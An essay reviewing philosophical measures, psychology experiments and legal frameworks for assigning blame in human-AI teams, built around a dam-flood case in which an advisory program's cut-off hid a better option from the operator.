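The designer who chose the cut-off gets a different score from the operator because the designer had an alternative with much smaller drawbacks. Showing the staged release would have taken a day of programming and caused no deaths. If we take the flood as given, and assume that the operator would have used the option if it had been shown, the designer's score for the flooded homes is 1. Strictly, we should use the chances at the time the designer acted, when nobody knew that a flood was coming. With a 2% chance each year of such a flood and a display that stays in use for ten years, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about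 18%. The designer then scores 0.18, which is still more than the operator's 0.10.

Scores for different people need not add up to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss fishermen who all overfish until the stocks collapse. Each may score very low, because the others would have ruined the stocks anyway, but together they score close to 1. Similarly, if we treat the operator and the adviser as one agent, that agent had all the information it needed for a staged release and scores 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave the question of how to divide a group's score among its members to further research. It would be a mistake to give the operator the share that the adviser cannot bear, because that would make the operator a moral crumple zone.

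### How far to trust the numbers

The figure of 0.10 depends heavily on N. The operator scores 0.03 when N is 37, about 0.50 when it is 72, and about 0.91 when it is 400. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the size of the discount is somewhat subjective and expect N to vary with the situation. But N must exceed the cost of every listed option, even one that nobody would consider. Suppose the operator could have blown up the dam, which would certainly have killed 400 people. Listing that option forces N above 400 and raises the operator's blame for the flooded homes from 0.10 to more than 0.91. A terrible option that the operator rightly ignored should not make them more to blame. The score of 1 for an operator who knew about the staged release is more robust because it is the same for every permitted N.

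Whoever calculates the score also decides which options to count. If they count the staged release because it was physically possible, the operator scores 1 despite never having heard of it. That seems unjust, and counting only options the operator knew or should have known about avoids it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find that their definition of an intentional act also depends on which options are counted. A person with a gun to their head acts intentionally if the model includes being shot as an option, but unintentionally if it includes only the act they performed.

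The modeller also has to choose whose costs to include. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner mostly mean burdens such as effort, danger and emotional upheaval, though they leave the list partly to the modeller. They describe someone who diverts the trolley to save five people as "fully blameworthy" for the one death. This fits their formula if the five deaths do not count as a cost of leaving the lever alone. If costs are counted the same way for the operator, the operator would score 1 for flooding the homes even if no staged release had existed.

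Few people would call that blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that others might describe such a person as responsible for the death but not to blame for it. The measure is closer to blame if it counts deaths among other people as costs, as the dam calculation does, and closer to what Porter and colleagues mean by being the author of a harm if it doesn't. Even when those deaths are counted, the score is only part of a judgment about moral responsibility. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat causing the harm and intending it as separate ingredients of moral responsibility, and do not say how to combine them. On their account, the operator did not intend to flood anyone, because the operator would still have opened the gate if the channel had been empty.

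### What each party should have known

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) adapts the measure to systems in which a machine handles the cases it is confident about and refers the rest to a person. It compares such a system with one in which people decide everything. If adding the machine makes mistakes more likely, the decision to add it receives some blame, reduced to reflect the effort the machine saves.

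One way to trace responsibility for a single mistake is to ask whether a person working alone would also have made it. If not, the mistake was avoidable, and this approach assigns responsibility to the AI and to whoever designed the rule for referring cases. If so, the mistake was inevitable, and responsibility depends on whether the AI referred the case. It lies with the human who decided if the AI referred the case, and with the AI and the rule's designer if it did not.

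Surprisingly, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin hold an AI responsible for failing to refer a case to a person even when the referral would have changed nothing. They judge the AI by the knowledge it should have rather than by its actual effect, and argue that a trustworthy system should always consider that a person might be able to help. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had already allowed for this kind of standard in their example of the lazy doctor, and Qi and colleagues extend it to the machine in a human-machine team.

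A test of the scheme used 5,863 chest X-rays, with a weaker program as the AI and a stronger one standing in for the doctor. The combined system made 73 avoidable mistakes and 85 inevitable ones, and the AI had referred only two of the 85. The scheme therefore makes the stand-in doctor responsible for two mistakes, and the AI and its designers for the other 156. The stand-in doctor would also have got 83 of those 156 wrong. In those 83 cases, it seems better to fault the designers for a bad referral rule than to blame them for the misdiagnoses. Similarly, a junior doctor who fails to call a consultant about a patient nobody could have saved has done something wrong, but did not cause the death.

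The two referred cases raise the opposite worry, because the person has to answer for them even though they were, by definition, beyond the ability of both the person and the AI. If responsibility here includes blame, this is what the principle of alternative possibilities was meant to prevent.

The scheme does not properly handle cases like the dam, where the adviser referred the decision to a human but gave an incomplete list of options. If an operator working without the adviser would have phoned the upstream reservoir, the flooding was avoidable and whoever designed the adviser must answer for it. If the operator would not have phoned, the scheme classes the flooding as inevitable and referred, and makes the operator responsible. That is the wrong result, because the adviser had already calculated the better option and its designer should have known that an operator can only use what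 the screen shows. Referring a case should shift responsibility to the human only if the human also receives the relevant information.

### Avoiding being a cause

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blame has an awkward result in Frankfurt's example. In their version, Jones poisons Smith, and if he had not, Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith. If Black was certain to succeed, the poisoning did not raise the chance of Smith's death, so Jones gets a blame score of 0 for the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable, though they note that such certainty is unrealistic. They compare Jones with a voter whose candidate the army would have installed anyway. A score of 0 suits the voter, who did nothing wrong by voting, but a poisoner should not escape blame because he would otherwise have been persuaded to shoot his victim.

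Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, avoid this result by asking whether a person could have avoided *being a cause* of the harm, even if they could not have prevented it. In their example, two snipers fire at the same victim, and either shot alone would have killed. The first sniper knows that the second will shoot whatever happens. The first sniper could not have saved the victim but could have avoided being a cause of the death by not shooting, and is therefore responsible for it.

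They define an action's "avoidance potential" as the number of situations in which it would not be a cause of the harm, counting only situations that could realistically arise from what other people do. Under their definition of responsibility, a person is responsible for a harm if their action was a cause of it and some acceptable alternative had a higher avoidance potential.

The definition matters for teams because machines often provide a backup. Suppose the adviser will open the gate at midnight unless the operator already has, and the operator opens it at 11.50. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure, the operator scores 0 for the flooded homes, because they would have flooded ten minutes later anyway. Braham and van Hees would hold the operator responsible for the flooding if the operator could acceptably have waited. Here, that responsibility may well mean credit for giving the town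 ten more minutes of safety. On their account, "the machine would have done it anyway" is no defence.

The definition relies on the word "acceptable", or "eligible" in Braham and van Hees's *Voids or Fragmentation*, so a person with only one acceptable option is excused as fully as a person with only one option. A driver who gives up a car at gunpoint is not responsible for the bank robbery in which the carjacker uses it, because nobody could reasonably demand that the driver risk death. *Voids or Fragmentation* makes the same point about a bank teller, who is not responsible for a robbery if they could not have stopped it or could have done so only by seriously risking their life.

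Applied to the dam, this definition clears the operator of all blame for the flooded homes, because nobody could reasonably have demanded a closed gate with 40 people below a failing dam. This answer is neater than a score of 0.10, but it depends on which alternatives are acceptable, and Braham and van Hees offer no theory of that. If the choice had been between flooding the six homes and flooding seven others, someone else would have to decide whether the operator could reasonably have chosen the seven before their definition could be applied. They also assume that everyone knows all the options and is unsure only of what other people will do, so their definition does not yet cover cases where a display hides an option.

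### The dilemma of restricting an overseer's options

If responsibility depends on having acceptable alternatives, anyone who designs a control screen partly determines how responsible its user can be. *Don't blame me* describes the resulting dilemma. People who monitor automated systems get bored and distracted, so there are good safety reasons to stop them from choosing the most dangerous actions. But an overseer is responsible for an outcome only if they understand the situation and causally contribute to it, and restricting their actions weakens that contribution. In the extreme case, the overseer is a scapegoat. A restriction that improves safety can therefore defeat one purpose of human oversight, which is to make somebody responsible.

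An experiment in the same paper gives some idea of how much safety a designer gains by narrowing the options. The 274 participants watched a simulated delivery drone get into ten emergencies. In each, they had up to seven seconds to choose from six actions, of which a program had greyed out none, two, four or five. Participants with one action left made better decisions than everyone else, but those with two left did not do significantly better than those with all six. In this task, narrowing the options improved decisions only when one action remained. Participants could also reject every action, but they did so less than 2% of the time, and this could not rescue the drone. *Don't blame me* asks whether the law should require human oversight at all in such conditions.

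The result makes the program look better than it is, because the program never removed the right action in the nine rounds used to measure accuracy. A participant with one option left could do well just by accepting it. The dam's adviser removed the best option, and a human could have corrected this only by noticing that something was missing. Designers who are confident that their software will never make that mistake have a case for removing the human's choice. Others need the human to catch the mistake, which a person cannot do without seeing the options the software removed.

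*Don't blame me* also considers a program that offers one suitable action and one unsuitable one. It concludes that oversight would then be ineffective and that holding the human responsible would be unreasonable. The dam operator's screen offered a similar choice. The operator did not decide which options were listed, so the conclusion is right about the list itself, but the operator can still answer for rejecting the closed-gate option.

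Part of the dilemma comes from treating a blocked option as if it were a hidden one. In the drone experiment, blocked actions were greyed out but stayed on the screen. If the dam's display had greyed out the staged release and added "takes three hours", the operator could have phoned the upstream reservoir and asked whether three hours was soon enough. The restriction would still have protected a tired operator from a rash choice. The display could show only the best few greyed-out options, to avoid bringing back the clutter that operators complained about.

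Some restrictions are worth having even though they leave the operator no choice. A dam's owner might reasonably lock the gate controls so that nobody can keep the gate closed once the dam is close to failing. The operator's button could then only open the gate, and the owner who ordered the lock should be held responsible for opening it. The owner should explain this to the operators and downstream households when it installs the lock, because after a flood it will be tempting to say that a human was in charge.

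## How people assign blame in experiments

Neighbours, journalists and jurors will form their own opinions about who is to blame for the flood, whatever philosophers conclude about the operator's choice. Psychologists study such opinions by giving people a description of a harm and asking them how responsible each party is. The results help to predict whom people will blame, but they cannot show whether that blame is justified, because most people could be wrong.

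How much the results should matter to philosophers depends on whether our practices of holding one another responsible, including reactions such as resentment, determine who is responsible. Oimann and Tollon trace this dispute to a 1962 paper by Peter Strawson. His followers think they do, so evidence about the practices is evidence about responsibility itself. Their opponents think a person's control and knowledge determine it. Even Strawson's followers usually add that a reaction must be fitting, so a majority opinion would not settle who is responsible.

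There is also a practical reason to study these opinions. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) argues that people may not comply with rules that assign responsibility in ways they find arbitrary.

Most experiments on human-machine teams describe a mistake, and participants have to work out who made it. When every option causes harm, there may be no mistake, so the results of these experiments may not apply.

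### Mistakes by a human and an AI working together

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on teams, from four online experiments with 1,801 English-speaking participants. Each experiment described a team of two that processed loan applications at a bank. One member was human, and the other was either an AI system or a second human employee. An internal investigation found that the team had done something wrong, but nothing indicated which member was at fault. Participants divided responsibility between the two members on a slider from 0 to 100, where a higher score assigned more of it to the first human.

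| What the team did | Whom participants scored | Participants | Score beside an AI | Score beside a human | Effect size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Discriminated against applicants | Themselves | 302 | 48 | 41 | 0.24 |
| 2a. Falsified clients' finances, so that clients borrowed too much | An employee | 602 (with 2b) | 65 | 51 | 0.71 |
| 2b. Put wrong file numbers on applications | An employee | 602 (with 2a) | 65 | 54 | 0.60 |
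| 3. Lent people more than they could repay | Themselves | 296 | 59 | 48 | 0.52 |
| 4a. Discriminated against applicants | Someone called Jo | 601 (with 4b) | 64 | 55 | 0.40 |
| 4b. Discriminated against applicants | Themselves | 601 (with 4a) | 56 | 45 | 0.46 |

The effect size is the difference between the two scores divided by the typical spread of answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

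In every comparison, participants held the human more responsible when the human worked with an AI than with another human. They did so even when they imagined themselves on the team and had a selfish reason to blame the machine. The seriousness of the harm made no significant difference.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. In the second experiment, participants also divided 100 points for autonomy between the two team members, giving the human about 70 beside an AI and about 53 beside another employee. In the statistical analysis, this difference accounted for about 44% of the effect on responsibility. The results did not support two other explanations. Working with an AI did not make participants feel that their own worth was under threat. Participants saw less of a mind in the AI than in a colleague, but this did not predict how they divided responsibility.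 Nyilasy and colleagues conclude that people see the AI as limited more by its role in the organisation than by its mental abilities.

The autonomy explanation is plausible but not firmly established. Participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, so some may have adjusted the second answer to fit the first. None of the four experiments varied how much freedom the AI had.

In the first experiment, the average participant paired with an AI scored 48, meaning they held the AI slightly more responsible than themselves. They would have held a human colleague even more responsible. People also disagreed much more about the AI. In the falsification scenario, the spread of answers was about twice as wide for the human-AI team as for the two employees, whom most participants treated nearly equally.

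Part of the result came from the slider, because any responsibility that participants took off the AI had to go to the human and could not go to the bank or the software supplier. Nyilasy and colleagues treat an even split as the correct answer when no evidence points to either the human or the AI, which is doubtful if machines cannot deserve blame.

### When people know who broke the rules

*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) seems to contradict the bank experiments. In three studies, 628 participants read about a human and a machine that acted independently of each other and both contributed to a harm. The stories concerned automated driving, medicine and military decisions, and in each one an agent either broke a norm or kept to it. Participants blamed agents that broke a norm more than those that kept to it, and the difference was about the same for humans and machines. In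 the third study, the more participants blamed either agent, the less they blamed the other.

Both sets of results could be right. Participants in the bank experiments knew only that the team had done wrong, so they had to guess who was at fault and may have chosen whoever had more freedom to act. Meier and colleagues told participants who had broken a norm, so there was less to guess. The bank's AI was also half of a team working within an employer's procedures, whereas the machines in the other studies acted on their own. If people blame whoever could have acted differently, they will judge an independent machine much as they judge a person, but when a machine is closely controlled, they will blame the human working with it instead. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that their effect might reverse if the AI had broad authority or if strict procedures bound the human.

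*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* reports an experiment in which 300 participants were given scenarios about a legal decision with low, moderate or high AI involvement. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average rating of the human's responsibility fell from 5.56 at low involvement to 3.87 at high involvement, while their rating of the AI's rose from 1.99 to 4.76. The AI's rating rose by more than the human's fell, which a single slider dividing responsibility between them could not have shown. The result is not very surprising, since the scenarios also stated how much authority the human had.

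People do not always blame humans and machines equally, even when they know who was at fault. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* describes a study in which almost 5,000 people considered accidents in cars that a human and a machine drove together. When both had made mistakes, people blamed the human more. Perhaps they expect the human in a shared car to supervise the machine, which they would not expect if the two were acting independently.

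The dam's adviser is more like the bank's AI than an independent machine, because it could not open the gate and people had decided what it would display. If the public thought someone in the control room had made a mistake, they would probably put most of the responsibility on the operator.

### Blame beyond the pair

*In the loop, out of sync* reports one of the few experiments that also measured the responsibility assigned to people who did not operate the machine. Participants read about a patient who died after a hospital's AI system wrongly gave them low priority. They rated the responsibility of the AI, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

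The first experiment, with 260 people, varied whether the nurse had to approve each decision, could step in when necessary, or had no control once the system was running. Ratings hardly differed between the first two roles, although scholars and regulators give a lot of attention to the difference between approving and supervising. Ratings of the nurse, the IT staff and the board changed substantially only when the nurse had no control, and the nurse's changed most. Ratings of the AI stayed about the same throughout. If this holds for dams, an operator who only supervises an automatic gate can expect about as much blame for a mistake as one who has to approve each opening.

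The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system met two conditions for meaningful human control. The system had to respond reliably to the reasons that the people involved considered decisive, and at least one person had to understand it well enough for its behaviour to be traceable to them. When the system failed these conditions, participants blamed the IT staff and the board more, but their rating of the nurse barely changed. The increases were modest, as the system's design accounted for only about 2% of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3% for the board.

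This suggests that once the public learned about the display's cut-off, they might blame the supplier and the owner more without blaming the dam operator any less. The operator could then remain a moral crumple zone even after a thorough inquiry. *Don't blame me* found something similar among people who were themselves overseeing an AI. They held the AI and its developer just as responsible when the program left them six options as when it left them only one.

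Bad advice does not relieve the person who follows it of much responsibility. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) asked participants to divide 100 points of responsibility between an adviser and someone who had followed the adviser's selfish advice. Human advisers received 37.8 points on average and AI advisers 35.7, so the person who acted kept more than 60 points in both cases. Participants did not punish that person less for following a human than for following an AI. The experiment did not test mistakes or choices between harms, but it suggests that replacing a human adviser with an AI makes little difference to how observers judge the person who decides.

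### Forced choices by a human or a machine

Research on forced choices began with agents who decide alone. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, were the first to compare how people judge humans and robots in a trolley-type dilemma. In two online experiments with 316 participants, people expected a robot more strongly than a human to sacrifice one person to save several others, and they blamed a robot more than a human for not doing so. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, later found a similar pattern in Japan and the United States.

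The reason for the extra blame is uncertain. In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Malle and Scheutz (2021) summarise research on artificial agents that make life-and-death decisions, including robots that can kill. They report that people apply the same norms to humans and machines when asked how each *should* decide. This is hard to reconcile with the higher expectations of robots in 2015, and it suggests that the extra blame may have another source, such as which excuses people accept. Many of us can sympathise with a person who could not bring themselves to kill, but few would feel the same sympathy for a robot.

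The pattern may not apply to the dam's adviser, because the machine's appearance matters. *I Need Your Advice…* (2021) describes a 2016 experiment in which participants blamed mechanical-looking robots more for doing nothing than for acting, but blamed humans, humanlike robots and AIs without a body more for acting. The adviser has no body, so if it controlled the gate itself, people might blame it more for flooding the channel than for leaving the town in danger.

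*I Need Your Advice…* also reports a new experiment that is closer to a team decision, because the robot only recommended what to do. Participants rated how much blame the adviser deserved.

| Recommendation | Blame for a human adviser | Blame for a robot adviser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act | 3.30 | 4.16 |
| Do nothing | 3.39 | 5.26 |

When the advice was to do nothing, there was very strong evidence that people blamed robots more. The data were about 70 times as likely if there was a real difference as if there was none. When the advice was to act, *I Need Your Advice…* treats the evidence as inconclusive. The ratings measured only blame for the adviser, so we can't tell from them whether a robot's advice changed the blame for the person who received it.

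*Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*, published by Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues in 2025, reports eight experiments with 5,837 participants. People approved less of withdrawing a patient's life support when an AI made the decision than when a human doctor did. The gap remained when the AI only recommended the withdrawal. It disappeared when the doctor, human or AI, kept the patient on life support, and also in cases of active euthanasia, such as giving a lethal injection at the patient's request. The gap arose partly because people thought the AI was less competent and less able to explain itself.

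So people do not want machines to be more willing than humans to end a life in every case. In a trolley case, several people die if the machine does not act, whereas keeping one patient on life support need not lead to anyone else's death. Opening the spillway gate is more like the trolley case. But the gap in approval remained when the AI only gave advice, so the operator might face more disapproval for acting on a program's recommendation than for acting on an engineer's. However, Laakasuo and colleagues measured approval of the decision, and people can disapprove of how someone decided without blaming them for the harm.

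In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, participants saw less moral agency in an AI than in a human driver. The paper suggests that they condemn the AI more strongly because they think it can do only what it is programmed to do. In the bank experiments, by contrast, the AI's apparent lack of autonomy seemed to move responsibility away from it. The two reactions are compatible, since someone can object to a machine making a life-and-death decision and still think that a human must answer for it. In the driving study, perceptions of moral agency depended more on whether the choice sacrificed a few people to save many than on whether a human or an AI had made it.

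### What the person who decides feels

The experiments so far mostly measure what observers think. A group at Belgium's Royal Military Academy has instead put cadets and officers in the decision-maker's position. *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023), the pilot study, gave 31 cadets a true forced choice. They played drone operators watching a simplified radar display. If they did not fire on an enemy, five allied soldiers would die. If they fired, they had a 10% to 50% chance of killing 10, 20 or 30 nearby allies. With 30 allies nearby, a 10% risk meant three expected deaths, which made firing the lesser evil, but a 50% risk meant 15.

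Each cadet worked with three levels of support and afterwards rated their own responsibility from −100 to 100.

| Support from the machine | Average felt responsibility | Choices with the fewest expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A basic aid for judging distances | 84 | 94.1% |
| A scale that also showed the risk to allies | 72 | 92.6% |
| A recommendation to fire or not | 59 | 95.8% |

The percentages include easy trials with no enemy or no risk to allies. In the difficult trials alone, cadets chose the option with fewer expected deaths 84% of the time. A recommendation therefore improved their decisions slightly at most, but they felt much less responsible with it than with the basic aid. The drop in felt responsibility from the risk scale to the recommendation was not statistically significant on its own.

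Salatino and colleagues also measured indirectly how much control the cadets felt. People tend to perceive less time between an action and its effect when they act voluntarily, so the cadets estimated the delay between confirming their choice and hearing a tone. The machine's support made no significant difference to these estimates. Cadets may have felt just as much in control with the machine but thought it reasonable to report less responsibility, or the study may have been too small to detect a difference.

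A later experiment found a smaller drop. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) tested 36 cadets and officers, who this time had to weigh attacking enemies against risks to allies, civilians and infrastructure. They had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide, with or without an AI's recommendation. On the same scale, average felt responsibility was 75.2 without the AI and 69.1 with it. Time pressure lowered it from 73.3 to 70.8. In the morally difficult trials, participants attacked about 60% of the time.

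In both experiments, people still felt largely responsible when a machine helped them. But they may also follow a machine that is wrong. In *Split-Second Decisions*, a similar drone experiment, some of the AI's suggestions were obviously mistaken. Cadets and officers were more likely to make a wrong and morally questionable choice when the AI recommended it, though time pressure did not make this worse. They also seemed to adjust their sense of responsibility when the AI gave bad advice. The dam operator could not do this without knowing that the adviser had hidden an option.

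The order of advice also matters. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) found that cadets changed their answers to a military dilemma after hearing a recommendation. After a later recommendation to put civilians first, most of those cadets changed again, often back to their original position. Tossell and colleagues recommend that AI advisers present competing values at the same time. At the dam, that would mean showing the dangers to the town and the channel together, as the operator's screen did for the options it listed.

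The drone and bank experiments made different comparisons, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. The drone experiments compared working with a machine to working with less help or none. In the bank experiments, people took more responsibility when working with an AI than with a human. People might feel most responsible when working alone, less when working with an AI, and least when working with a colleague. That order would explain both results, but neither set of experiments included all three conditions.

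### An experiment on a shared lesser evil

Almost all of this evidence comes from short written stories or simple simulations, and small changes in wording can alter the results. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* reports seven experiments on this effect. When a story described a robot as if it had thoughts and intentions, participants held it more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones. After the researchers removed those descriptions and clarified the question about responsibility, the pattern reversed. Across these studies, many participants were online volunteers with nothing at stake, and the drone operators all came from one military academy. Their judgments might differ from those of a jury that had listened to the drowned resident's family.

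The larger problem is that few experiments have participants judge everyone involved when a human and an AI choose a lesser evil together. The bank experiments involve a team but no forced choice. Most of the trolley experiments force the choice on a person or machine acting alone. The drone operators did face a forced choice as part of a team, but they judged only themselves.

A version of the dam case could fill this gap. Participants would read about an operator who opened the gate on the advice of either an engineer or an AI. A third of them would read that the dam was in no danger, which would make opening the gate a plain mistake. Another third would read that opening it was the lesser evil and that no better option existed. The rest would first see only the two options on the operator's screen and rate how much each party was to blame. They would then learn about the hidden staged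 release and rate everyone again, which would show whether they blame the operator less once they can blame the designer, or blame the designer as well.

Participants should rate the operator, the adviser, the supplier and the owner on separate scales, so they can blame all of them or nobody. They should also answer separate questions about who caused the harm, who owes the family an explanation, who deserves blame and who should pay. People who think the operator chose rightly might still want an explanation, and a single question about "responsibility" would hide this.

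The experiment would need about 1,200 people, with 200 in each of its six groups. This assumes that having an AI adviser instead of a human one raises the operator's blame by an effect size of 0.4 after a mistake but not at all after a lesser evil, and that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

In a second stage, other people could play the operator in a simulated flood, working alone, with an engineer or with an AI, and then say how responsible they felt. Observers would watch recordings of the same decisions and assign blame. Researchers could then measure directly whether operators who work with an AI feel less responsible than the public considers them to be.

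## What the proposed accountability frameworks would do

The experiments suggest that people may keep blaming an operator even after they learn that a designer hid the best option. Lawyers, engineers and philosophers have proposed several ways to settle such cases more fairly. In the dam case, a complete framework would specify who must explain the flood to the six households, who pays them, and what has to change before the next flood. Most proposals cover only one or two of these.

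### The chain of responsibility

Walker-Munro and Assaad borrow their framework from Australian road haulage law. A lorry driver who falls asleep at the wheel may have had a timetable that left no time for rest. Australia's Heavy Vehicle National Law therefore places a safety duty on everyone who influences the journey, including the people who schedule it and load the lorry. Each must make their own activities as safe as is reasonably practicable. After a crash, investigators check whether any of these people breached their duty. Breaches can lead to financial penalties or, in severe cases, prison.

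Walker-Munro and Assaad would give the same duty to everyone involved in a military human-machine team, and they list examples for seven stages from design to deployment abroad. Five of the stages have close equivalents at the dam.

| Stage | A duty they propose | At the dam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | Ask whether each function is suitable for automation | Decide whether software should drop options before a person sees them |
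| Testing | Test in every intended setting, and turn any fault that cannot be fixed into a mandatory warning | Replay slow floods, and print "omits options that take over an hour" on the screen |
| Contract | State the intended use and disclose every possible safety issue | Tell the owner about the cut-off |
| In service | Do not rely on the maker's tests, and let only competent people operate the system | Run flood drills and train the operator |
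| Deployment | Make sure a human can intervene at any time | Keep the gate under the operator's control |

What is reasonably practicable depends on which safeguards were available, whether they suited the situation, and whether their cost was proportionate to the risk. Under this test, a designer with time to plan must do more than an operator facing a rising river. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), which Devitt quotes, the UK Supreme Court similarly held that a breach of duty is easier to find in decisions about training and equipment, made when there was time to assess the risks, than in decisions made during a conflict.

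The test can be stricter than a simple comparison of costs. Australian workplace safety law uses the same phrase, and one consideration is whether the cost of a safeguard is *grossly* disproportionate to the risk. In the version of the dam case with the smaller flood risk, the finance director saved about £87,000 by postponing the spillway repairs, while the expected damage to the homes was about £45,000. The saving was less than twice the expected damage, which is hardly gross disproportion, and the delay also put residents' lives at risk, so the finance director could well have breached the duty.

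### Whether it matters who decided

Walker-Munro and Assaad claim that under their scheme it doesn't matter whether the human or the machine made the decision, because investigators look at the safeguards and everything that led up to the harm. Yet they also hold a human liable for acting on false data without verifying it in some other way. On their account, a fighter pilot who relies on an automated system and bombs a target without visually checking it may bear part of the punishment.

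The two claims are compatible if the pilot's fault is failing to check the target, which would be a fault no matter who picked it. But investigators still have to decide whether a check was reasonably practicable. A visual check that is easy on a clear day may be impossible through cloud. Investigators therefore have to ask what the pilot could have known and whether there were suitable alternatives, and these are two of the conditions for blame that the scheme was meant to avoid.

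At the dam, the equivalent check was a phone call to the upstream reservoir. The call was reasonably practicable if the operator's training had covered the slow options missing from the list, but if the owner had told operators that the list was complete, it is hard to see what the operator failed to do. Almost any check looks easy after an accident, so an investigator who asked only whether the operator *could* have phoned would find the last human in the chain at fault nearly every time, and the scheme would create the moral crumple zones it ought to prevent.

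Investigators also need evidence, but Walker-Munro and Assaad accept that trade secrets and military secrecy may keep a system's code out of court, and that judges and jurors may not understand the code even if they see it. They propose giving courts suitable powers of inquiry and teaching lawyers about AI, which is sensible but would take a long time.

They also concede that the scheme would probably bring in a "state of the art" defence, which excuses defects that no reasonably practicable test could have found when the product was made. The defence wouldn't help the supplier here, because anyone could have found the cut-off by replaying old floods with the setting on and off. It might help a supplier whose adviser had learned to rank slow options low, so the defence is strongest for the systems that people understand least. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers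 products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, deals with part of the problem. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively hard to prove. But the directive keeps a version of the same defence.

Penalties under the chain of responsibility normally go to the state, so the households could get compensation only by suing whoever had breached the duty. If the storm alone forced the choice and everyone had taken reasonable precautions, nobody would have breached the duty, and the households would get nothing.

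### A map of who is responsible for what

Porter and colleagues, at the University of York, propose a way to organise the facts before anyone debates penalties. An investigator completes the sentence "A is responsible for O" as many times as the case requires, where A is a person, an institution or an AI system, and O is a decision, action, omission or consequence. An asterisk marks anything a machine decided, did or omitted, as a reminder that investigators must trace liability and moral responsibility back to the people who built, used or regulated it.

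Their example is a crewless cargo ship that an operator steers from the shore. The operator sees that the ship is on course to hit another vessel, but the connection fails before they can send a command. The ship switches to autonomous mode. Rain and a crust of salt on the camera lenses keep its sensors from detecting the other vessel, and the collision kills several of that vessel's crew. Porter and colleagues map the case in four steps:

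1. Choose the consequence to explain, which here is the collision.
2. Trace it back to the events that caused it, such as the missing command and the ship's failure to turn.
3. Trace those events to the people, institutions and systems that caused them.
4. Add the tasks and duties that each of them had.

An investigator can then ask about legal liability and moral responsibility. The operator's failure to send a command helped cause the collision, but it was involuntary because the connection was lost. The operator therefore does not seem morally responsible, unless they could have done something else, such as raise an alarm. The investigator can trace the salty lenses to the owner who should have maintained the cameras, the company that installed them, and the manufacturer that should have expected sea water. Some of these parties could face charges as serious as manslaughter if they grossly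 neglected a duty of care.

A map of the dam case might look like this.

| Event | Who or what | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opened the gate | Operator | Caused the flooding knowingly and must explain it, but failed in no duty |
| Left out the staged release* | Adviser | Was a cause, but has no duties, so trace it to people |
| Set the cut-off | Designer | Could have foreseen that slow options would matter, so possibly to blame |
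| Accepted the display without asking what it left out | Owner | Possibly negligent |
| Allowed homes in the channel | Council | Was a cause; any blame depends on what it knew and whether it warned anyone |

The households can use the map to see whom to question and about what. The map also separates causing the flood from deserving blame for it, which could protect the operator from a hasty press report.

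However, the method starts from the harm that happened, so the map leaves out the 40 people who did not drown, and with them the operator's reason for opening the gate. In a forced choice, an investigator should draw a second map for the harm that was avoided, showing who was in danger and who had put them there. The investigator also has to choose which causes to include. Porter and colleagues leave the weather out of their ship map, which is reasonable for a collision they trace to poor maintenance, but leaving the storm out of the dam map would suggest that people had caused the whole problem.

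Porter and colleagues present the method as preparation for solving such problems. To determine who should pay, someone would have to combine it with a rule about compensation.

### Interviews and a safety scorecard

Devitt wants organisations to find out how a human-machine team divides responsibility before anyone gets hurt. She extends the critical decision method, an established technique in which researchers interview people about how they made a difficult decision. Her additional questions cover three subjects:

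- Agency: at which points did you feel free to apply your own considerations, and at which did you not?
- Capability: when did you feel that you had the skills and knowledge to decide, and when exactly did that stop?
- Responsibility: when did you feel responsible, and how did you work out which person or system was responsible at each point?

Researchers would combine the answers with existing tests of situational awareness, meaning how well someone understands their surroundings. Devitt expects the results to reveal gaps in training and flaws in the screen's design, and perhaps to predict how an inquiry would assign responsibility.

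The dam's owner could put its operators through a simulated flood and interview them afterwards. The interviews would be good at detecting pressure, such as an operator feeling unable to disagree with the advisory program, but worse at detecting options hidden from the operators. An operator who had never heard of a staged release could honestly report feeling free, capable and responsible. The owner should therefore compare the options operators thought they had with the full list in the program's log, and ask them what the program might have left out.

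The scorecard comes from a 2021 project for the workplace safety regulator in New South Wales. Researchers reviewed the literature and consulted AI experts, safety professionals, regulators and organisations that used AI. They grouped Australia's eight AI ethics principles under three headings: the human condition, worker safety and oversight. The scorecard lets users rate the risks at each stage, from the first idea to everyday use. The people consulted expected AI to affect workers' minds more than their bodies. Devitt adds military examples, such as pilots who fly by hand so rarely that they cannot take over in an emergency.

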